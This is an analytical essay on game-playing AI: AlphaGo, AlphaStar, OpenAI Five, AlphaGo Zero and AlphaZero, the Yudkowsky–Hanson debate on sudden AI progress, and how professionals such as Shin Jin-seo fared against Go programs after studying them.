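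Tightening the limit on AlphaStar's actions made the program much weaker, but relaxing it unexpectedly made the program weaker too. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that with more actions available, AlphaStar spent its training perfecting small fights and explored fewer strategies. So the limit may have improved its play as well as making the contest fairer.

AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), Wünsch says playing it felt "very fair", although he had advised the company and is an author of the paper. Komincz found the games compelling but could still spot some weaknesses. The program played under anonymous accounts and did not know who its opponents were, so neither side could prepare for the other. This avoided the one-sided lack of information that Lee faced but, as Vinyals and colleagues admit, they therefore did not measure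 how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

OpenAI did run such a test with OpenAI Five, its program for Dota 2. In this game between two teams of five, each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying a building in the other side's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the program took 217 milliseconds on average to react, a little faster than the 250 they give as typical for humans. It also received all the visible information at every step, while a person has to click around to find it. Berner and colleagues didn't think this biased the comparison much. Critics disagreed, and pointed to moments when the program interrupted spells or combined attacks in ways that looked impossible for people.

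OpenAI also simplified the game. OpenAI Five could use only 17 of the 117 heroes, and human-written scripts chose which items to buy. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), it lost two games to top players in August 2018, after OpenAI had removed what it considered the last major restriction. The choice of heroes was still restricted. In April 2019 a stronger version beat the world champions, OG, two games to none.

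Neither company limited how much its program could practise. AlphaStar started from 971,000 recorded human games and then trained for 44 days against a league of its own versions. DeepMind ran 16,000 games at a time for each of the twelve programs it was training. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that OpenAI Five had played 45,000 years of Dota, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019). A person who played eight hours a day for 15 years would have five years of play, so 45,000 years is about 9,000 such careers. The developers treated superhuman eyesight and reflexes as problems to correct, but accepted superhuman amounts of practice as a normal way to become good.

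Five days after OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. OpenAI knew that an earlier version for single players was vulnerable to clever strategies, and wanted to find out whether the team version was too. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and that OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of them. The 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned. Without those games, the program still won 4,075 out of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent. According to GamesBeat, all the play against people amounted to roughly what the program generated in 12 minutes of self-play.

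OpenAI Five lost 42 games to 29 teams. One team won ten of those games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), and Canaan and colleagues add that it won them in a row. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. This team had very probably learned how to beat the program, which had not learned to counter such play in 45,000 years of practice.

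Chollet uses the trial as evidence that OpenAI Five was "very brittle", since players below championship level found reliable ways to beat it within days. Brockman, quoted by PCGamesInsider.biz, was more favourable, saying that players had catalogued the program's weaknesses but nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. Both descriptions fit the results, but Chollet's makes the problem sound more common than it was. More than 99 per cent of the teams never won a game, and Engadget counted only three others that won three in a row. Still, one team showed that a program could beat the world champions and remain vulnerable to people who had time to study it.

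### How much practice programs need now

A program that trained on a large number of games did not necessarily need that many. After OpenAI Five had finished training, OpenAI trained a second version from scratch with the final settings. The second version used about a fifth of the computing power and won more than 98 per cent of its games against the original. Much of the original's training had gone into adapting to new versions of the game and to changes its developers made along the way.

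By 2025, however, some leading systems were practising more than AlphaGo, and on harder problems. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more. That is about 1,000 generated proofs for every human one, compared with AlphaGo Fan's roughly 190 self-play games for every human game. Each attempt at a proof takes very few resources because the checking is automatic. Where this is true, the evidence of 2025 favours those who regard learning from so much practice as a strength.

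Developments since 2016 have also weakened the idea that learning from huge amounts of data makes a system narrow. Lake and colleagues doubted that larger data sets and more computing power would be enough to give neural networks the broad knowledge people rely on, although they thought the possibility deserved more work. Large language models have since come much closer to that breadth. Silver and Sutton describe single models, trained on enormous quantities of human writing, that write poetry, solve physics problems and help diagnose illnesses. AlphaGo could only play Go, but that now looks more like a result of training it only on Go than of training it on so many games.

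None of this makes AlphaGo an efficient learner. As a direct test of their criticism, Lake and colleagues proposed building a program that reaches professional strength from only 50,000 games. AlphaProof's 100 million proofs don't show whether that is possible, because its developers had no need to use fewer. Silver and Sutton's own plans may make efficiency more important, since they want programs to learn over months or years from patients, students and laboratory experiments, and a program can't replay one patient's recovery 30 million times.

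## Whether AlphaGo needed the human game records

Most of AlphaGo's experience came from self-play, but its training started with about 160,000 games between people. If those games were the main source of its strength, Lee lost to a program that had learned its skill from thousands of other players, and his defeat would be weaker evidence that a program can master Go through its own practice.

Nobody knew in 2016 whether AlphaGo needed the human games. Hassabis had mentioned that a version might be trained by self-play alone. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought such a version would probably take much longer to learn and might never beat the best human, according to *What next for the computer Go program?*. In October 2017 DeepMind published its results for such a version, AlphaGo Zero. It began with random play and the rules of Go, never trained on a human game, and became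 stronger than every earlier version.

### The training loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero one neural network in place of the separate policy and value networks. It takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its only inputs are each side's stones over the last eight positions and whose turn it is. It needs the earlier positions because the rules forbid repeating a position. DeepMind dropped the hand-made inputs about liberties and ladders. It also dropped the playouts, so the search depends on the network to judge unfinished positions.

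The method works because a search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The program runs 1,600 simulations for each move of a training game, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6, move B 0.1 and all the other moves together 0.3, and estimates the position at v = 0.2. The search finds that A leads to bad positions and visits it only 400 times, compared with 1,000 visits for B and 200 for the rest. The shares of visits are therefore 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, which are a better guide to the best move than the network's original probabilities.

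The program picks its move at random with these shares as the odds, and plays on to the end of the game. The result, z, is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if they lost. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make this quantity smaller:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c × (sum of squared weights)

π is a move's share of the visits, p is the probability the network gave it, and Σ sums over the moves. If the player wins, the first term in the example is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and it shrinks as v rises towards 1. The second term is 1.72, with all the other moves grouped as one. It would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if the network's probabilities matched the shares of visits. The last term discourages large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training data.

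After many such adjustments the network favours B from the start, so the next search can use its simulations on the replies to B. This lets it look further ahead and produce a better target for the next round of training. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write that the program "becomes its own teacher". The training is also much more precise because each move has its own target, whereas the reinforcement learning of 2016 rewarded every move of a won game, including the bad ones.

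A program that learns only from itself could get stuck in its own patterns of play. To reduce this risk, DeepMind added random noise to the move probabilities at the root of each search, so that the search could try even moves the network rated as hopeless. DeepMind also used a new network to generate training games only if it won at least 55 per cent of its games against the current best network.

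This loop can start without a strong player. The first games are close to random, but the program is given the rules and can score a finished game correctly, so even those games contain some information about which positions win. After three hours, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, it had learned the basics of life and death, influence and territory. In a game from hour 70, White won by half a point after several battles and a complicated ko fight.

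### One hundred games to nil

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won all 100 games against the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, with the same two hours of thinking time as in Seoul. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games, and this version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

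| Version | Started from human games | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 tensor processing units | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 tensor processing units | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 4 tensor processing units | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's matches against the version that beat Lee Sedol and against Master, a later version, are easy to confuse. AlphaGo Zero took about 21 days to reach Master's level, but Nature Asia writes in a press release on the paper that it could defeat all previous versions after a few days and almost 5 million games.

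The famous 100–0 score reveals little about whether AlphaGo needed the human games, because DeepMind had changed so much else. The 2021 paper *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* attributes about 600 Elo points to merging the two networks and another 600 to residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers that make very deep networks easier to train. Together, these gains exceed Master's 1,119-point lead over AlphaGo Lee. Master started from human games and would also have beaten AlphaGo Lee easily.

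The match against Master is a better comparison. Master already used the new network design and learning method, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made inputs and the playouts. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 rating points predicts about 87 wins in 100 games, close to the actual 89. The result is good evidence that starting from human games gave no lasting advantage, but weaker evidence that it did any harm, because the two programs also differed in their inputs and search, and perhaps in training time.

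Other groups soon repeated the basic result, so strong play from self-play alone did not depend on an unpublished DeepMind technique. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released the open-source Leela Zero within a week of the paper, and volunteers' computers supplied its training games. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes another replication, ELF OpenGo, which reached superhuman level after two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors. It won all 20 of its games against top professionals.

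### The same network trained on human games

For a more direct comparison, DeepMind trained a network with the same design as the three-day AlphaGo Zero to predict moves in the KGS games. At first this network was far stronger. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the self-taught network overtook it after about 20 hours and reached a rating above 4,000, while the human-trained network levelled off about 500 points lower.

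DeepMind then tested both networks on games between professionals. The human-trained network was always better at predicting the next move, and AlphaGo Zero's first choice matched the professional's only about half the time. But after about 15 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better at predicting who would win.

Many positions have several moves of nearly equal value, and two excellent players may well choose differently, so the disagreement doesn't mean that professionals play a bad move every other turn. But it shows why accuracy at predicting human moves, which DeepMind had used to measure progress in 2016, stops being a good measure once a program is stronger than the people it imitates.

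The experiment compared a network trained on a fixed collection of games by strong amateurs with one that kept receiving new games from an improving player. It shows that there is a limit to how well a network can play by imitating those amateur games, but AlphaGo Lee followed imitation with months of self-play. Summaries tend to leave out that the experiment didn't test how well a program does if it starts with human games and then switches to the new training loop. The closest evidence on that question comes from Master.

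AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what was in the records, including many joseki, the standard corner sequences that players have worked out over centuries. After ten hours of training it preferred a weak corner move. After 47 hours it most often played an invasion at the 3-3 point, which is common in professional games, and it later switched to a new variation. Mok Jin-seok, who directed the South Korean national team, said after watching a few games that it seemed to play more like a human than its predecessors. Human players had evidently got a lot right, so a program that learns some of it from them gets good information sooner.

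### Chess and shogi

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied nearly the same method to two more games. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go separately, with the same settings apart from the amount of exploration noise. Each time it played 100 games against a leading program:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Training games |
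|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 | – | 40 | 21 million |

AlphaZero's extension to chess matters here because Go might have been a special case. Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board and its moves are simple, which suits this kind of network. Chess has neither advantage, yet AlphaZero didn't need the centuries of human chess theory either. It found all twelve of the most popular human openings for itself. It also had to search far more selectively than Stockfish, because it examined only 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined about 70 million.

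### Whether AlphaGo Zero was a blank slate

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it did nothing of the kind. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, treats the abilities of any person or machine as depending on four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

The letters stand for built-in algorithms, representations and knowledge, and for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be minimal, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights. AlphaGo Zero had much more built in. Programmers supplied the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board. They chose convolutional layers, which apply the same weights all over the board, so that a pattern learned in one corner helps in the others. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting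 a position makes no difference. Most of the paper's 17 authors knew Go well, and one was Fan Hui.

Marcus compares this with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no rules or tree search built in. He suspects that DeepMind tried that system on Go, failed, and didn't report it, though he has no evidence. He mainly concludes that AlphaGo Zero illustrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

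Later programs make it possible to test most items on his list one at a time. The symmetries were not essential. *Learning to Play* points out that AlphaZero did not use them and still slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaZero needed 21 million games, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million. A program that uses the symmetries can count each position eight times, so they probably saved a lot of practice.

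Removing the rules was harder, but DeepMind largely managed it with MuZero in 2019. MuZero learns its own model of what follows from a move and searches with that instead of using programmed rules. It matched AlphaZero's level in the board games, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it also achieved state-of-the-art results on Atari games. MuZero answers a good part of Marcus's 2018 objection that DeepMind's Go programs could not learn rules and that nobody had shown the method working outside games of perfect information.

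His argument looks strongest on tree search. AlphaZero and MuZero both kept it, and when DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero's finished network without any search, its rating was 3,055, more than 2,000 points lower than with search. Both sides more or less agree that convolution is useful, since Silver, Hubert and colleagues themselves explain how well it suits Go.

Marcus is right that "blank slate" was the wrong description, and that one can't infer from Go that other hard problems would yield to the same machinery. But none of the built-in parts contains any Go strategy. Neither tree search nor the rules include the fact that corners are easier to enclose than the centre, for example. AlphaGo Zero could have learned such things from human game records, but it learned them without any, so his objection doesn't change the conclusion about the records. Some enthusiasts needed correcting far more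 than DeepMind did. Canaan and colleagues cite an article that describes AlphaGo Zero as an example of AI becoming "smart and self-aware".

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

AlphaGo Zero also revived an argument about how suddenly AI might become powerful. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one AI project could "foom", meaning improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, if someone found the right design. Hanson expected progress to come from many organisations that each contribute specialised tools and knowledge, so no single project would get far ahead.

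Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He takes Hanson to have argued that the need for accumulated human knowledge would prevent rapid gains. Yet AlphaGo Zero, he argues, played better than its predecessors without using centuries of human knowledge about Go. One laboratory had achieved this with a simpler program than before, and in about two years Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to playing far better than any human. They had done so without redesigning themselves, the mechanism he had stressed in the debate. He recalls having said, "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and thinks events have proved him right.

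Hanson replied that the debate was about how fast one system could gain on the whole world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and Go is a single task. Computer science already had simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. In his experience, software that does many things needs complicated combinations of tools, and their details matter more than any one design. He thought most gains come in many small steps, but a single innovation can sometimes greatly improve one product, so a leap in Go was not clearly unusual for software. He wanted data showing that some class of AI software produces jumps that are both unusually large and unusually broad before he would change his mind.

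The disagreement depends on whether a lesson from one narrow task carries over to general ability, and AlphaGo Zero alone could hardly settle that. Yudkowsky conceded that the program was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which self-play is easy. His remark about accumulated skills also goes too far, because the program rediscovered many of them. The quick replications count against the idea that one laboratory would stay far ahead, at least once it has published its method.

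Later developments also count against Hanson's view. He wrote at the time that, at past rates of progress, AI with human breadth might take centuries. Large language models now handle a very wide range of tasks with one fairly simple design, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But they learned to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are evidence for the value of accumulated human knowledge, while AlphaGo Zero was evidence against it.

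### What follows for the program that beat Lee

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says of the 2017 result that none of the human data was necessary. This is true of playing strength, since a program can play better than AlphaGo Lee without training on human games. Such strength therefore does not have to come from people. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes a commentary in which the computer scientist Satinder Singh went further, arguing that programs trained by reinforcement learning can greatly outperform programs that depend on human expertise. This holds for AlphaGo Zero compared with the network trained to imitate human moves, but AlphaGo Lee used both human games and reinforcement learning.

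Nobody trained AlphaGo Lee's design from random play, so it is unknown whether it could have done without the human records. In AlphaGo Fan, a network trained to imitate human moves guided the search and played the openings of the value network's training games, so human play influenced the design at several points. The training loop that made human games unnecessary was published 19 months after the match. Even with that loop, the self-taught network trailed the one trained on human games for most of the first day of training, so the records probably gave a team preparing for a match in March 2016 a valuable head start.

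Dropping the human games also did not close the experience gap. The three-day version of AlphaGo Zero had played about 100 times as many games as the roughly 49,000 in Lee's career, and the 40-day version nearly 600 times as many. Silver and Hassabis write that AlphaGo Zero accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days, which is accurate as a measure of elapsed time but not of the number of games played.

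The finished program played on four tensor processing units, but training it took far more hardware than some reports implied. AlphaZero took 0.2 seconds for 800 simulations in Go, and at that speed a single machine would have needed about twelve years to play 4.9 million games of 200 moves. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have run something like 1,500 such machines at once.

AlphaGo Zero needed fewer games than AlphaGo Fan, which had used about 30 million to train its value network. But AlphaGo Fan's networks played those games without search, with about one network evaluation per move, while AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. If each simulation counts as one evaluation, AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run took around 260 times as many evaluations. Had Lee played AlphaGo Zero in 2016, he would have faced an opponent that had learned without human games but still had far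 more practice than he could ever get.

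## What players achieved once they could study the programs

Lee prepared for AlphaGo by studying five games played by an older, much weaker version. Nobody can replay the match with a better-informed Lee, but professionals have since played strong programs that they knew more about than Lee knew about AlphaGo. Some had seen dozens of their opponent's recent games. From 2018, professionals could also download programs stronger than the one that beat Lee and practise against them.

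### What Lee learned between games

Lee could study the March 2016 version only by playing it. According to Fortune, he told reporters that the program wasn't perfect and asked his supporters to keep watching.

In game 4 Lee played White, as he had in game 2, and began by repeating his moves from that game. AlphaGo gave the same replies, so the first 11 moves of the two games are identical. Lee was the first to deviate, at move 12. He had made the useful discovery that AlphaGo would follow him into an opening he had already seen.

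Lee then changed his strategy, taking secure territory along the edges and letting AlphaGo build up the centre, which he intended to break into later. AlphaGo was very good at collecting small advantages and winning by a little, so Lee made the game depend on whether he could break into the centre, and he did so with move 78.

Lee's plan was clearly a response to the first three games, but it didn't put him ahead. It led to a position where one brilliant move could turn the game, but he still had to find it.

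Game 5 is a poor test of whether Lee was catching up. After game 4 he said that AlphaGo seemed to have more trouble when it played Black. By asking for Black in game 5, he gave the program the colour he thought it handled better, and he lost a close game. His three losses, a win and a loss also fit a player who learned nothing. If he had a one-in-five chance of winning each game, he would lose the first three and win at least one of the last two about 18 per cent of the time.

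### Sixty games online and three against Ke Jie

At the end of December 2016 an unknown player, mostly using the name Master, began beating professionals on two Asian Go servers. In about a week it won 60 games against opponents including Ke Jie, Iyama Yuta and Park Jung-hwan, one of South Korea's best players. The professional Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan to the first person to beat it, but nobody did. On 4 January DeepMind revealed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo.

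By then the professionals could study all five games from Seoul and the three self-play games that DeepMind had published in September, but this did not visibly help them. However, they did not know for certain whom they were playing, and most of the games allowed 30 seconds a move or less, which suits a program. Master was also rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and a player that far behind wins about one game in 630. Even if all 60 opponents had been as strong as AlphaGo Lee, Master would have had about a 90% chance of winning every game. The 60 losses are therefore almost no evidence of how well a prepared professional would have done against the 2016 version.

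Ke Jie's match in May 2017 came closer to what critics of the Seoul match wanted. He could study 60 recent games by Master, a version close to his opponent, including some he had lost himself, and he borrowed ideas from them. In his first game he invaded a corner early at the 3-3 point, a move Master had made popular. He lost that game by half a point and resigned the other two. AlphaGo gave away points whenever that made a win safer, so the half-point margin does not mean he nearly won.

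So even a good supply of game records was not enough on its own for Ke Jie, the best player in the world, to beat AlphaGo. He still could not test his plans against the program. He also faced Master, which DeepMind estimated at the time was three stones stronger than the version Lee had played, so his defeat is weak evidence about how much the same records would have helped Lee.

Professionals were later able to play against the programs themselves, but the programs kept winning even games. Asia Business Daily's *Korean AI 'Handol' VS Chinese AI 'Jueyi'* describes Handol, a program by the South Korean games company NHN that the public could play online. In December 2018 it beat five top South Korean professionals in a row, the last of them Shin Jin-seo, who was then ranked first in the country. Version 2.0 of Handol won more than 90 per cent of its games against version 1.0, and version 3.0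 did the same against 2.0. Each step is worth at least 380 rating points, so anyone who had practised against the original release would, like Lee, have prepared for a weaker opponent than the one they faced.

Lee chose Handol as his opponent for his retirement match in December 2019. He won the first game with a two-stone handicap, lost the second without a handicap, and lost the third with two stones again.

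### How studying programs changed human play

Studying a program can reveal habits that a player can exploit only against that program, but it can also improve the player's Go against any opponent. This general improvement is easier to measure, though not from games between people, because if all professionals improved equally, their results against one another would stay the same. Researchers have therefore used a strong program as a fixed standard.

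In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (PNAS, 2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues compared more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a program preferred. For each position, the program estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. If the program's move gave 52 per cent and the professional's 49, the professional had given up three percentage points. The comparison required 58 billion simulated game patterns, about 10,000 for each human move.

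The quality of players' decisions had changed fairly little for decades, but it rose markedly after programs overtook people. Professionals also began to play more novel moves, ones that had not appeared in the earlier games, and novelty became associated with better play. The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to leave traditional strategies and explore.

Memorising the program's moves explains part of the players' improvement, but about 60 per cent of the gain came from better moves that differed from the program's choice. It is harder to exclude the possibility that the program rated the players' moves highly because they had learned from programs, since no evaluator of comparable strength learned Go in a very different way. There is also no group of professionals who went without the programs, so the study cannot rule out that something else improved play in the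 same years.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2025), Sukwoong Choi, Hyo Kang and colleagues compared 749,190 moves that professionals played from 2015 to 2019, before and after strong programs became publicly available, with the moves such a program would have chosen. Players made fewer and smaller errors afterwards, and improved most early in the game. Less skilled professionals gained more than the best. Younger players also gained more than older ones, as did players in countries with more exposure to AI. These last two differences make it more likely that the programs caused the improvement, since a general rise in standards would not obviously produce them.

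Lee, by contrast, said in a lecture on 16 July 2026 that AI had widened the gap between the top players and the rest, because the top players make better use of it. 서울신문 reported the lecture in *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해”* (2026) ("Lee Sedol, ten years after the AlphaGo match: top players use AI well"). In 2024 Lee had written that students can learn far more by studying games played by AI.

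Both could be right about different things. Choi and colleagues studied the first few years, when the easiest lessons were in the opening, which anyone can memorise. Once every professional knows the same openings, the game depends more on the middle, where players must understand why a program rates a move highly to use that knowledge in a new position. Strong players are probably better at that. But Lee was giving his impression, without figures that anyone can check, so the measurements are better evidence for the years up to 2019.

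The studies suggest that Lee would have become a somewhat better player if he had had access to a strong program for long enough before the match in Seoul. They don't show how much better he would have done against AlphaGo, because they measured professionals' play against a standard and didn't include games between professionals and AlphaGo.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, by then ranked first in the world, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, a program he had been free to study for years. The Hankyung media group held the match to mark ten years since Lee's, and the Korea Baduk Association ran it.

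The American researcher David Wu created KataGo, an open-source Go program. 하 (2026), in *바둑 세계 1위 신진서, AI 카타고와 2국 승리…1승1패 균형* ("World number one Shin Jin-seo beats KataGo in game 2"), notes that professionals use it widely for research and training, and broadcasters use it for commentary. Shin could use KataGo to evaluate any position, including those from his own games and from plans he meant to use against it.

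Shin did not think this would be enough for an even game. He said that beating AI without a handicap was now impossible, that three stones would probably favour him and that two were worth a try (이, 2026, *"2점 깔고 도전합니다"... 신진서 9단이 '3억+제네시스' 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, "I'll take two stones"). He received 50 million won for each game and another 50 million for each win, plus a car if he won at least twice.

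If moving first is worth five to seven points, two handicap stones are worth 15 to 21. They amount to Black moving first and White then passing. The pass loses White twice the value of the first move, because the advantage of moving next goes to Black instead. The published estimates fall inside this range. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) ("Shin Jin-seo levels the score against KataGo with two stones") puts Shin's lead at the start at 18.5 points, and 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) ("Shin Jin-seo defeats KataGo") puts it at about 17.

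The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, followed by one 30-second overtime period. KataGo had no overall limit but had to make each move within 20 seconds and, according to the newspaper 羊城晚报, stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Game 2 took about 4 hours 50 minutes, of which KataGo could have used at most 48 minutes for its 145 moves. Shin therefore averaged at least 100 seconds a move, five times the most KataGo was allowed.

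KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to IT之家. These are gaming cards from 2020 that draw about 350 watts each, so together they used about 1.4 kilowatts. AlphaGo Fan's graphics processors would have used about 25 times as much.

| Game | Date (July 2026) | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 245 | KataGo won by resignation |
| 2 | 19 | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

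Shin began game 1 with an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning and lost. KataGo surprised him in the opening, his estimated chance began to fall after move 70, and by move 102 he was behind. The 99 per cent figure was never realistic for him, because such estimates come from a program that learned by playing against itself and describe how often such a program would win in Shin's place.

Before game 2, Shin still had his head start but no longer expected to win all three games. He chose a very long corner sequence known as Mi's flying dagger, after the professional Mi Yuting, which Go players have analysed in great depth with AI. It lasted until move 53 and settled almost a quarter of the board. This helped Shin because it left KataGo less room to start fights while he still had a big enough lead.

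The plan nearly failed in the middle game. At move 160 Shin cut off some white stones in the centre. This increased his lead from six points to eight but made the position more complicated, and his estimated chance of winning fell for the first time, from 99 to 98 per cent. When KataGo counterattacked, the estimate dropped as low as 89 per cent before he found the right sequence. Shin said afterwards that for a while he had thought he was going to lose. No professional had beaten KataGo in an official game before, with or without a handicap, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* ("Shin Jin-seo gets past AI with two stones") (천, 2026).

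Game 3 was calmer. KataGo changed its opening, Shin answered solidly, and they mostly divided up territory. From move 80 Shin attacked along the top and built a large framework towards the centre, which gave him enough territory to decide the game early. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) ("World's top-ranked player beats AI with two stones") says this matched the plan he had described beforehand, to avoid fights and keep secure territory. The reports describe sound, cautious Go and mention none of the tricks that adversarial policies (programs trained to beat one particular opponent) have found against KataGo.

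### How much of this was preparation

정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* ("Ten years after AlphaGo, AI and humans meet again"), attributes the win in game 2 to a strategy that Shin had prepared for more than a month. The column also praises the match's sponsor at length, but a month of preparation is believable for such a match. Shin still lost game 1, and 羊城晚报 describes his approach in game 2 as a quick adjustment after that defeat, with less adventurous play. Some of what helped him may therefore have come from the first game, as some of what helped Lee in game 4 came from the first three.

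The comparison with 2016 is difficult because almost every condition changed at once.

| | Lee and AlphaGo, 2016 | Shin and KataGo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the program | None, only five games by an older version | Free to download, play and question |
| Handicap | None | Two stones, about 17 to 18.5 points |
| Human's time | Two hours, then three 60-second periods | Five hours, then one 30-second period |
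| Program's time | The same as Lee's | At most 20 seconds a move |
| Calculation on the human's turns | Yes | No |
| Hardware | Probably 48 tensor processing units | Four gaming graphics cards |
| Human's score | 1–4 | 2–1 |

The handicap certainly mattered most. KataGo gained 14 points on Shin in game 2, cutting his lead from 18.5 points to 4.5, and seven in game 3. If he had started level and lost ground at the same rate, he would have lost both games. This estimate is rough, because a player who is far ahead can give up points for safety, and Shin would have played differently in an even game. Still, it agrees with his own view that he could not have won an even game.

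The time limits may have mattered too. In *Can't stop AI in Go*, Kim quotes a player who lost to a program even with two handicap stones, then "barely" won when it had 20 seconds a move and he had unlimited time. One person's informal games are weak evidence, but the 20-second limit was the same as in Shin's match.

A better argument that Shin's preparation helped comes from KataGo's record against other professionals who took two stones, which was overwhelming according to the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, as cited by 观察者网. Those professionals could also download KataGo, so access alone does not explain Shin's two wins. He may have won because he prepared for this particular match, because he is stronger than they are, or because the time limits were more favorable to him. Nobody has tested these explanations by having comparable players face KataGo with the same handicap and time limits, and giving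 only some of them a month to prepare.

Three games are also too few to estimate Shin's chances precisely. The result is statistically compatible with anywhere from about a 9 to a 99 per cent chance of winning each game at this handicap. A hopeless match is unlikely, though, because with a 5 per cent chance per game he would have won two or more of the three less than 1 per cent of the time. Most people in the Go world had thought a single win would be a success, so they had probably underestimated him.

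Shin said he had not beaten AI but was sure he had narrowed the gap (김, 2026, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, "Not a win over AI, but certainty that the gap has narrowed"). His claim is plausible, although he had no earlier two-stone match against the same program to compare this one with.

The match may be more informative about AlphaGo Lee than about KataGo. DeepMind thought Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and KataGo is probably at least as strong as Master. If Shin can now play evenly against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, he should be about one stone stronger than the program that beat Lee. Each step is uncertain. The three-stone estimate came from games between programs, which tend to exaggerate differences in strength, and Shin had far more time than KataGo. Still, it is reasonable to think that the best professional of 2026, after years of study with programs,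 would be the favourite against the AlphaGo of March 2016.

That would not mean Lee could have closed the gap in the five months after AlphaGo played Fan Hui. Shin had years with these programs, and part of his advantage comes from learning better Go from them, which takes longer than learning one opponent's habits. A few weeks with AlphaGo Lee might have helped Lee win another game, perhaps more, since he won one without any access. It is hard to be more precise without a match against AlphaGo itself. 이 reports that a game between Shin and AlphaGo was proposed for Hassabis's visit to South Korea in April 2026, but that Google objected and the game never took place.

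## What deliberate searches for weaknesses in Go programs found

Access to an opponent can help much more than general study if the opponent keeps making the same mistake, because a player who knows about it can plan a whole game around it. AlphaGo badly misjudged a position in game 4 against Lee, and since 2022 researchers have found much worse errors in KataGo by training other programs to look for them.

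### Move 78

AlphaGo, playing Black, had a strong position in game 4 until Lee's wedge at move 78. Redmond called the move "really brilliant" and said it enabled Lee to win, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016).

When AlphaGo made its mistaken reply at move 79, its value network still estimated its chance of winning at around 70 per cent. The estimate dropped sharply only at move 87. Hassabis posted both figures on Twitter during the game, according to WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016).

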